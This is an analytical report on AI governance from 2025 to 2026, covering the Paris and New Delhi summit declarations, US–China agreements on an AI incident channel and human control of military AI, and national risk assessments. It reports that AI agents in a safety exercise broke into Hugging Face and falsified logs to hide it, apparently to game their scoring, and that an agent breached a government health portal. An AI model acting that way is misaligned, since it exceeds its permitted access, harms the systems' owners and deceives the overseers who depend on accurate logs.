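Vance spoke for about 15 minutes on the second day, in his first speech abroad as vice president. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety, which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He thought such conferences tended to be too "risk averse". He later said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025) but by building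 power plants and chip factories.

He made four main points. American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States wanted to be other countries' partner of choice. Excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and the administration would not let anyone use American AI for authoritarian censorship. AI should also create jobs, and he said it would "never replace human beings".

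Most of his complaints concerned existing European laws. He objected to the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to police some content, and to the cost to small firms of complying with the EU's data protection rules. He was open to some international rules, and asked for "international regulatory regimes" that help people create AI technology instead of strangling it.

Vance did describe one threat. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) quoted him as saying that some authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance, and that his administration would block them. He appeared to mean China, whose vice-premier was also a guest. So the speech isn't evidence that Washington considered AI harmless, but the danger Vance chose to discuss was a rival government, which could not have been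 included in a text that China was also supposed to endorse.

China's representative, vice-premier Zhang Guoqing, sounded more concerned about safety than the American representative. PYMNTS reported that he said China wanted to work with other countries on AI security. The Paris text also suited China better than Bletchley's. It included open models, help for developing countries and a role for the UN, all of which China had called for in its October 2023 initiative, and it placed no requirements on China about frontier models. These reasons could easily explain China's endorsement even if Beijing had not become less worried.

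### Why Britain and the United States refused

The UK and the US had opposite reasons for refusing to sign, though reports of the summit usually put the two refusals in one sentence, as in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with "much of" the statement but objected that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security. Five months later, Twycross (2025), a junior minister, repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

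The text supports both complaints. The word "security" does not appear, and "secure" appears only in two lists of adjectives. An opening note limits the text to civil uses of AI, which excludes much of what a government would call national security. "Governance" appears five times, but mostly where the governments support or "take notes of" discussions already under way elsewhere.

The US government published no reasons for staying out. CSIS reported that the government disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. According to PYMNTS, a source close to the organisers had expected the Americans to stay out because they resisted strict regulation. Vance's speech supports this explanation, but the statement doesn't call for regulation or use the word. The Americans probably objected to the general approach, and to Europe's laws, more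 than to any obligation in the text.

If France had added a firm passage on national security and a clear plan for global governance, it would have met Britain's stated objections but made the American ones worse, at least on governance. The Law Gazette similarly wrote at the time that the two governments had declined to sign "apparently for contrary reasons". It would be a mistake to count both as countries that turned away from AI safety, at least judging by what they said.

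Many people doubted that Britain had given its real reason. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. *The Paris AI Summit*, a paper from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, says the refusal "appears to be driven" partly by strategic alignment with the United States. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Trump had also just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium that would affect Britain, which gave the government a motive for not annoying him. A Downing Street spokesman denied the connection, saying "This isn't about the US".

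RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggested a kinder reading, that Britain may have been willing to defend the Bletchley legacy. A British government source told PYMNTS that Britain had concerns about specific language that it could not get amended. The source didn't identify the language, so this is hard to check. Britain's conduct in New Delhi a year later is a better test.

### How many signed in Paris

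Accounts of the summit give at least five different totals for the signatories, mostly because they counted differently. On 11 February the Élysée listed 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60, and the Canadian list is the same. The BBC wrote of "60 countries", counting the two organisations as countries. The Law Gazette wrote of 60 national governments plus the two organisations, counting the organisations twice.

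Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI counted 57 states as signatories, along with bodies such as the UN and the OECD. That count fits the later list of 73 entries published with the AI Action Summit statement. The list omits Cambodia but still has 58 lines for states because Estonia appears twice.

CSIS counted 61 "countries and regional blocs", and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64. Neither figure matches either list. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the French presidency had said more countries could still sign. Later signatures might explain a higher total, but the longer list contains no additional states. The safest figure is 58 states, 27 of them EU members.

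The lists also show that Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but, like Britain and the United States, not the Paris statement. Most reports left out these four countries' absence, and it is unclear whether they refused, as Britain did, or took no part.

### The critics and the organisers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked countries not to sign the statement because it considered the text extremely vague and unambitious. CSIS reported that many civil society organisations that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were now extremely disappointed. They argued that frontier models had become much more capable since then, which made guardrails more necessary.

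Andrew Dudfield of the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact told the BBC that by refusing to sign the Paris statement, Britain risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe AI. Other safety advocates thought nobody should sign it.

The dangers of AI were still discussed in Paris. CSIS noted that some of the roughly 100 side events focused on frontier AI and loss of control. But none of the companies that had published the safety frameworks promised in Seoul presented them at the summit. They showed new products instead. Researchers and officials who worried about severe risks held their own lively meetings, mostly with one another.

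The organisers made their case for the change more in how they described the summit than in replies to critics. Macron wanted AI to work in the public interest and argued that this required building it in Europe. He also supported regulation, saying "We need these rules for AI to move forward" on the same day that Vance warned against too many of them. Von der Leyen said that a focus on action was "exactly what we need right now". On this view, the earlier summits had identified the dangers, and governments now had to make the technology useful and spread it more fairly.

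Some academics agreed with the change on its merits. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI welcomed a shift away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats and towards sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. This is a fair defence of what the Paris governments added but a less convincing one of what they removed, because they could have covered both jobs and weapons in the same statement. The Bletchley declaration had covered public services, bias and privacy as well as the risk of catastrophe.

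The summit did little to build confidence in the series. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering a request to end the summits and concentrate on existing commitments, including those at the UN.

### The British and American institutes drop "safety"

Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. During the summit there had been rumours that Washington would do something similar, and later in 2025 the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) noted that the American body still convened the international network of such institutes.

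In English, "security" usually suggests protection against deliberate harm, such as an attack by terrorists or a hostile state. "Safety" also covers accidents and systems that escape control. The new British name therefore fits the reason Britain had just given for rejecting the Paris text, and the government soon changed its wording to match. On 11 February a Downing Street spokesman still spoke of ensuring that "safety is baked into AI". In July, Twycross wrote about "AI security" and did not use the noun "safety". The distinction is hard to preserve in translation, however. The Élysée's version of the Paris statement renders "AI safety" as "sécurité de l'IA", which an English reader could equally take to mean AI security.

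The American institute's new name drops "safety" without replacing it with a similar word, which brings it closer to Vance's speech. But a name is weak evidence of what an institute's staff work on, and even weaker evidence of what the government believes. In guidance issued in April 2025, the Trump administration still told federal agencies to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient", according to Brookings.

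### New Delhi: no risk, no harm, no safety

India opened its AI Impact Summit in February 2026 to 300,000 people. Brookings, whose researchers took part, called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The participants organized their declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars: access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency.

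The New Delhi declaration lists no severe harms and few mild ones. The governments mention AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, and they want training for workers, which implies that jobs will change. In the passage on secure AI, they note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". At Bletchley, the governments had said that "deepening our understanding" of potential risks was "especially urgent". The resemblance may be accidental, but the later sentence has "security aspects" in place of "risks" and "important" in place of "urgent", which shows how far the summits' emphasis had shifted in just over two years.

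Nearly everything else in the declaration is optional. The governments "take note of" six initiatives and "recognize" others, including a charter on spreading access to AI, most of which they describe as voluntary. They endorse "industry-led voluntary measures" for security. The companies' promises changed in a similar way. In Seoul, they made Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In New Delhi, they made two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The first was to help produce evidence about AI's effect on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*.

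The number of endorsers grew for several days. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave the same total of 88. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The Indian ministry's list adds Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, which makes 90 countries and 92 names in all, the total Brookings also used. Late signatures evidently explain the difference, unlike in Paris.

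The list includes the United States, Britain, China, Ukraine and Israel. It also includes Russia and Iran, neither of which had endorsed the Bletchley or Paris texts.

### What the United States could accept

On Friday 20 February, the head of the American delegation rejected global governance of AI while delegates were waiting for the leaders' statement, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), an AFP report. The declaration came out late the next day with American support.

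In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), Trump's technology adviser approved of the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but suspected it was mostly "cosmetic". He complained that too many forums kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the signatories of the Paris statement had promised to help start. He compared AI to nuclear power, which in his view people had abandoned for decades out of fear. He argued that policy focused on "safety and speculative risks" would protect established companies and keep poorer countries out of the AI economy.

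Kratsios also announced programmes to finance exports of American AI to developing countries and to send technical volunteers there. He told the delegates that their countries could have "AI sovereignty", meaning control over their own data, infrastructure and policies, by adopting American technology quickly and building on it.

Kratsios's speech can be reconciled with his government's endorsement of the declaration. Brookings suggested that Washington might be open to voluntary cooperation while still rejecting binding rules and new international bodies. The declaration's wording supports this reading. It does not contain the words "governance", "regulation" or "United Nations", and it promises to respect "national sovereignty". It also asks countries to adopt and deploy AI widely, which an American export programme needs. Kratsios had warned against "purely symbolic" international efforts.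 A sceptic might say that the declaration was one of them, but if so, endorsing it at least required no concessions from him.

The New Delhi declaration also omits most of what the United States had reportedly disliked in the Paris statement. It doesn't contain the words "inclusive", "diversity", "sustainable" or "climate". Fortune nevertheless described it as built around "inclusive, human-centric AI development", which fits the spirit of the summit better than the declaration's wording. Under Biden, the United States had accepted the Bletchley declaration, which uses "inclusive" six times.

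Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its earlier conduct. It had refused to sign the Paris statement on the grounds that the text lacked clarity on global governance and had too little on national security. The New Delhi declaration doesn't address global governance, and its mention of "potential security aspects" hardly answers the hard questions Britain had wanted to discuss. By the same standard, Britain should have refused again. Instead it made the same choice as the United States both times, which makes the suspicion of American influence more plausible than it was in February 2025 but doesn't prove it. Britain may have expected less from a text that wasn't presented as dealing with governance, or it may not have wanted to offend India.

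Six Bletchley countries were missing from the Paris list, and all but Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The removal of dangers from the text does not seem to explain their return, because France had already removed nearly all of them from the Paris statement and the United States still refused to sign. The New Delhi declaration has one fewer reference to risk than the Paris statement and four fewer to safety. It also drops every reference to governance, human rights, inclusivity and the UN, which are closer to what Washington had reportedly objected to.

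India may have had its own reasons for leaving out the dangers of AI, as France probably did. Since Trump returned to office, no summit has produced a text that warns of catastrophic harm but leaves out global governance, so the signatures don't show whether his administration would have refused to sign such a text.

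## The US–China agreements of 2026 on AI incidents and human control

In February 2026, the United States and China endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that mentioned no specific danger of AI. By the end of November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times, and their governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about AI incidents. Only the American side said that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

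These meetings suggest that governments still worried about the dangers of AI when they removed them from their summit statements in Paris. Otherwise, the two leading AI powers would have had little reason to set up a channel for emergencies a year and a half later.

### From non-state actors to incidents

At the Beijing meeting in May, the two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI. The details come from separate accounts. US Treasury Secretary Bessent stressed the planned "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors.

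Officials held the first session in September, shortly before Xi visited Washington. The Chinese commerce ministry called it the "first dialogue on AI" under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese press report, names Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, as the chairs. The trade setting makes the dialogue harder to interpret, because negotiators might take up AI risk out of real worry or because they need something to agree on.

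When the presidents met at the White House on 24 September, Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) reports that by the end of the visit they had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session due in November. CBS News attributed the announcement of the incident channel to both governments, making it the best-supported result of the three meetings.

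Two days after Xi returned home, a foreign journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China had changed its position. The journalist said that China had previously favoured a broad, multilateral approach, but that the new mechanism looked more like the narrow approach favoured by the United States, limited to safety and warnings between particular parties. According to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and added that China was also willing to talk to the United States. China seems to have accepted the American format while continuing to support a multilateral one.

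The September agreement can also cover incidents with no human culprit, whereas the danger Bessent had stressed in May, which called for a "protocol" on non-state actors, was people misusing AI.

### The agents that broke into other people's computers

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which is listed among the Paris signatories. The agents were taking part in a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, VOA reported, citing Reuters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to have been trying to learn how the exercise would score them. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

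Both cases come close to the "potential" danger that the ministers in Seoul described in 2024, systems that evade human oversight. They also showed that current models could break into real computer systems. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have ordered the attack on Hugging Face.

This creates a problem for two rival governments that criminals with AI tools don't. Suppose an American company's agent enters a computer at a Chinese power company while trying to finish an unrelated task. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might reasonably assume that the American government was behind it. The American government might not know it had happened. A warning could prevent retaliation if the Chinese officials believed it.

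Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be a likely reason to use the channel. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The attack on Hugging Face came two months after the Beijing meeting, so it can't explain why the two governments started talking. It may explain why they added an incident channel in September. The evidence for this is mostly the timing and the views of outside specialists. But the channel also fits incidents of this kind much better than it fits the May concern about non-state actors, since a terrorist group would not report its own attack to either government.

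### "Super intelligence" and its Chinese translation

The two governments use different names for what they are discussing. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and said in September that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News. The Chinese government kept the old term in its statement of 26 September, which called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although Reuters reported that Beijing also said it valued Washington's use of the new term. Two days later Guo again referred to artificial intelligence, as did the state news agency Xinhua in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

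A government that says it values another government's choice of words is politely declining to adopt them. Only the American side has said that China agreed to the term, and China's own usage suggests it did not.

According to Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), Trump rebuked a Fox News journalist on 28 November for saying "artificial intelligence" rather than "super intelligence", and wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would "soon be making that term mandatory".

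The term "superintelligence" could easily mislead people about the threat. Researchers usually use it for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but in the Trump administration's usage it covers the AI that exists now. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* contains both meanings. One paragraph uses "SI" as another name for AI, and another quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warning about "superintelligence that is 1000x smarter" than humans. Someone who read only the name of the dialogue could conclude that Washington and Beijing were jointly preparing for the kind of system Wang describes, though nothing in the September terms shows that they are.

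### What the two sides said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had raised expectations in a speech in New York nine days earlier. He said the talks would guard against shared risks and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted them to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His wording resembles Xi's standard phrase about human control, so the two governments sound much alike on this general principle.

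The day after the meeting, Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC about an agreement on military AI. He described it in three ways, which Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quoted:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

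The first rule covers every military decision AI makes. The second covers only major actions, but for as long as they last. The third requires a human to be involved only at the launch of a major operation, so AI could then choose the targets. All three are broader than the Lima sentence of 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

They are also weaker than the Lima sentence in one respect, because that sentence required human "control" and Bessent said only that a human must be "involved". An officer who confirms a list of 200 targets in a minute is involved but may not be in control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* overstates what Bessent said.

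Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carried the Chinese account from Xinhua, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

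| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident channel, September | Agreed | Agreed |
| Name of the talks, September | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Human control in general, November | "Human judgment firmly in command" (before the meeting) | AI "always remains under human control" |
| Military decisions, November | Humans must be involved | Not mentioned |

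The Chinese omission doesn't prove Bessent wrong, since the formal Chinese readout from Lima had also left out military AI. But China had not supported any nuclear rule broader than the Lima sentence. If Xi accepted a rule about all major military operations, he went much further than China had before, and at least one of the governments would probably have written it down.

Neither seems to have done so. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The White House did not answer The Epoch Times' questions about it before Frudd published his report. Trump spoke more loosely, about "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes". In Shenzhen he said that he and Xi thought it positive to have safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" (translated from iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem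 hovořil*). When asked what that would involve, he said they had not discussed definitions.

That answer matters for Bessent's claim, since "major" and "involved" both need defining. They could mean that a commander must approve an operation as a whole, or that somebody must confirm each strike. American planners will soon have to decide which. In September the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones. Its work could comply with one of Bessent's three versions and violate another.

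The presidents most likely discussed military AI in general terms, found that they both favoured human involvement, and went no further. That would explain Bessent's enthusiasm, Trump's vagueness and the Chinese silence without anyone having lied. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, who joined them for a three-way meeting, gave an even vaguer account. According to iDNES.cz, he said all three leaders broadly agreed to pay attention to certain uses of AI to prevent security threats. The next opportunity to put anything in writing is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Reuters reported that Trump and Xi plan to meet again.

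### How an incident channel would have to work

A telephone line between two capitals is easy to set up, but making sure somebody knows when to use it is harder. The specialists VOA interviewed said three things would have to be in place.

1. Each government would need to learn about incidents from its own companies. Triolo said that both would first have to require major AI companies to report serious ones.
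2. The two governments would have to agree on a threshold, meaning how serious an incident must be before one side notifies the other.
3. Each side would need technical staff to assess reports and explain them to the other. Triolo suggested that they could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

The Hugging Face attack shows why the first step can fail even if a company is willing to report. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI learned only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, a channel that depended on the developer's report would have carried no warning for a week after the attack ended. The victim's government would therefore also need to be able to use the channel to ask whether an intrusion might be an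 accident. Public descriptions of the channel concentrate on warnings rather than on questions of this kind.

Mandatory reporting has some support in China too. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Airlines and manufacturers learn from each other's accidents this way, but they are competitors rather than military rivals, and their accident reports don't usually reveal how to attack an aircraft.

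The threshold is probably the hardest part to agree on. If it is too low, the staff will spend their time on harmless events and may stop taking warnings seriously, but if it is too high, a government may learn of a dangerous pattern only after the hospital has shut down. Chan's standard of serious physical or economic harm would be fairly easy to apply after an incident, but the Hugging Face attack, the clearest sign so far of what agents could do, might not have met it. A threshold based on behaviour, such as an agent entering any outside system without permission, would have covered the attack. But it would also oblige companies and governments to disclose many more of their failures to a rival.

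Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said that warnings should quickly reach the two leaders if an incident affects nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure. A channel is most useful for accidents, because a government that has attacked the other has no reason to announce it. The attacker might claim that the attack was an accident, however, and the other side would need some way to check. Technical evidence such as an agent's logs would help, although the agents at Hugging Face had tried to falsify theirs.

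Secrecy gives each government a reason to withhold warnings, because a useful warning reveals something about what a model can do and how its developer lost control of it. Triolo thought the channel could survive periods of tension, but said its durability would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information.

The alert threshold and procedures were still undecided when Trump flew to Shenzhen. Bessent had said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

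The two governments also need common terms for AI risks, as Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank in Beijing, has urged. The channel can hardly work without them. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who proposes to discuss AI *anquan* may have in mind a faulty model, a foreign cyberattack or both. The Americans have meanwhile renamed the technology itself. If officials on each side mean something different by "incident" or "loss of control", they will only appear to have agreed on a threshold written in those words. Even with common terms, the two governments might not be equally worried about the risks.

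A later session could have settled some of this. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next dialogue, though no other outlet seems to have given that date. Three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By 4 December, no report had appeared that the session took place. It may have taken place without publicity or been postponed.

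Modest expectations would be sensible in any case. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US–China relations allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim was for each side to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

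### Chip rules and "globalist regulation"

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from getting remote access to advanced AI chips. These companies had been able to rent computing power in data centres abroad without buying the chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent was preparing to discuss AI safety with China while his department drafted this measure to slow Chinese AI.

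China had complained about this combination before the rule came out. The state newspaper China Daily accused the United States of contradicting itself by advocating cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China (*中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险*, 2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese commerce ministry said it "firmly opposes" recent American trade restrictions, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*.

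The contradiction is smaller than China Daily claimed, because a government that considers powerful AI dangerous has reason both to keep it from a rival and to want a warning if something goes wrong. Bessent made this argument on CNBC, saying that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". His comments about where the danger comes from are harder to reconcile with a shared threat assessment. He called Chinese models "dangerous", claimed that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from them, and described American AI companies as "our shield against SI" (quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang*, 2026).

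The claim about attacks was wrong, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on American models. It also implies that the remedy is to stay ahead of China, as Bessent said the United States "must", which is different from the remedy the channel offers. If the threat is instead that any advanced model may act in ways its developer did not intend, the country that is ahead will face the problem first.

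According to VOA, Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, which he called "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". Xi called for cooperation on safety at the same summit (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Yet Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" and would work on them together. He said he would accept "reasonable" ones unless they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

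These statements can be reconciled if Trump objects mainly to rules made by international bodies and less to understandings with one other powerful leader. His administration's conduct fits that reading. It did not join the Paris statement, which supported discussions at the UN, and in New Delhi Michael Kratsios attacked the UN's dialogue on AI governance. Three months later, the administration agreed to a dialogue with Beijing.

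### Had the concern gone after Paris?

The Beijing agreement of May 2026 came before the Hugging Face attack, so American and Chinese officials already considered some AI risks worth discussing when the summit texts from Paris and New Delhi barely mentioned any. At least for misuse, those texts were a poor guide to the two governments' concerns.

The case of loss of control is less clear. Kratsios was still dismissing "speculative risks" in February, and the first agreement suited to accidents by autonomous agents came in September, after such an accident. The Trump administration may have worried about this all along and kept quiet, or the July attack may have changed some minds. The attack seems the more likely explanation, because a real intrusion is much harder to dismiss as speculation. If so, the concern had partly faded in Washington, or had never been strong in this administration,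 until events brought it back.

China's language had changed far less. Xi had been asking for AI to remain under human control since October 2023, while the joint summit texts became milder. Chinese specialists still worry about control, even those who want fast development. At a forum in Hong Kong after the Shenzhen meeting, specialists from China opposed calls by American AI executives to slow development. But one of these specialists, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, wanted restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, according to DonanımHaber.

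## What the American, British and Chinese governments say in their own risk assessments

By the end of 2026, the American and Chinese governments were using similar words about human control of AI, but there was little evidence of whether they feared the same thing. Governments also write about AI's dangers for their own ministers, legislatures and officials. Foreign delegations cannot remove phrases from those documents, so the documents should be a better guide than a summit text to what a government considers a threat.

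The governments' risk assessments have their own biases, and some of the differences between them reflect the jobs of the bodies that wrote them rather than what each government fears. The American assessments come from intelligence agencies, which mainly study foreign adversaries. In Britain, emergency planners and a testing institute cover AI risks separately. In China, the fullest account comes from a standards committee.

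### American intelligence in 2025

US law requires the intelligence agencies to report each year on threats worldwide. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies, publishes the report. The 2025 *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* sorts threats "by actor or perpetrator", first drug cartels and terrorists, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This arrangement has no obvious place for loss of control, because an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes is not a government, a criminal group or a terrorist group.

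The agencies wrote about AI mainly as something that rivals build and use. They judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The Chinese armed forces probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and support attack networks. In 2024, pro-China accounts used AI-generated newsreaders and profile pictures to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion. Russia was making deepfakes and had used AI in anti-drone equipment.

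The agencies noted, in the same paragraph as China's "intelligent weapons" and fake news, that Beijing had announced initiatives to win international support for its "vision of AI governance". They didn't name the initiatives, but they probably meant the one Xi announced in October 2023. They may also have meant the UN resolution on capacity-building. If so, their account of the threat from China included a text that American diplomats had sponsored eight months earlier.

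The agencies used Bletchley's word "catastrophic" in their chapters on China and Russia, but they applied it to the damage those countries' nuclear weapons could do to the United States.

### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

Four months later, the White House published its AI Action Plan. It is a policy document, not an assessment, but officials had to explain what they wanted to guard against. The first part of the plan, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), opens with the aim that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". Much of what follows is about removing regulation and getting companies and government agencies to use AI sooner.

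In one passage, the White House wrote that the inner workings of frontier AI systems "are poorly understood", and that even specialists often can't explain why a model produced a given output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The Bletchley governments had written much the same about the models' capabilities and concluded that the models might cause serious harm. The White House concluded instead that it would be difficult to use them in defence and other work "where lives are at stake".

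These two views may lead to similar research. The plan calls for a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), "AI control systems" and resistance to attack. A researcher who feared that models would escape human control would ask for roughly the same research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, would lead the programme with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the former AI Safety Institute.

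The plan also covers misuse. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed its recognition that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including from cyberattacks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI was to evaluate frontier models with their developers, and mentioned weapons of mass destruction as another danger. Ministers had named similar risks in paragraph 1.3 of their Seoul statement. The plan has no counterpart to paragraph 1.4, which covers systems that deceive people or copy themselves.

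Rivalry with China is a theme throughout the rest. The White House told the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, and told CAISI to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". At Bletchley, "alignment" had meant alignment with human intent, but American officials were now using the word for models that follow the wishes of their makers, or their makers' government, too closely.

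The plan recommends a list of priority military tasks to automate. Under the plan, when a task is successfully automated, the Pentagon should try to hand it over to AI permanently "as quickly as practicable". This could easily be compatible with human control of weapons, since many military tasks are clerical, but the passage also covers "major operational" functions. Planners will have to reconcile this with Bessent's later account of the Shenzhen agreement.

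Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025), an opinion article, criticized the plan for not addressing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence is usually defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The administration later adopted the word "superintelligence" for all AI.

### American intelligence in 2026

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, published in March 2026, gives AI its own section in a chapter on technology that also covers quantum computing. In language similar to Xi Jinping's, it says that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and of how people use AI.

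The sentence ends a paragraph that defines AI and notes the worldwide interest in it. The agencies did not explain how people might lose control, over which machines, or how soon. They returned to the subject once, after describing how armed forces and spies use AI. They wrote that these applications need "careful human engineering" to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them widely. That risk could be a drone picking the wrong target or a system pursuing aims of its own. The first reading seems more likely, because the paragraph is about targeting, weapons design and intelligence analysis.

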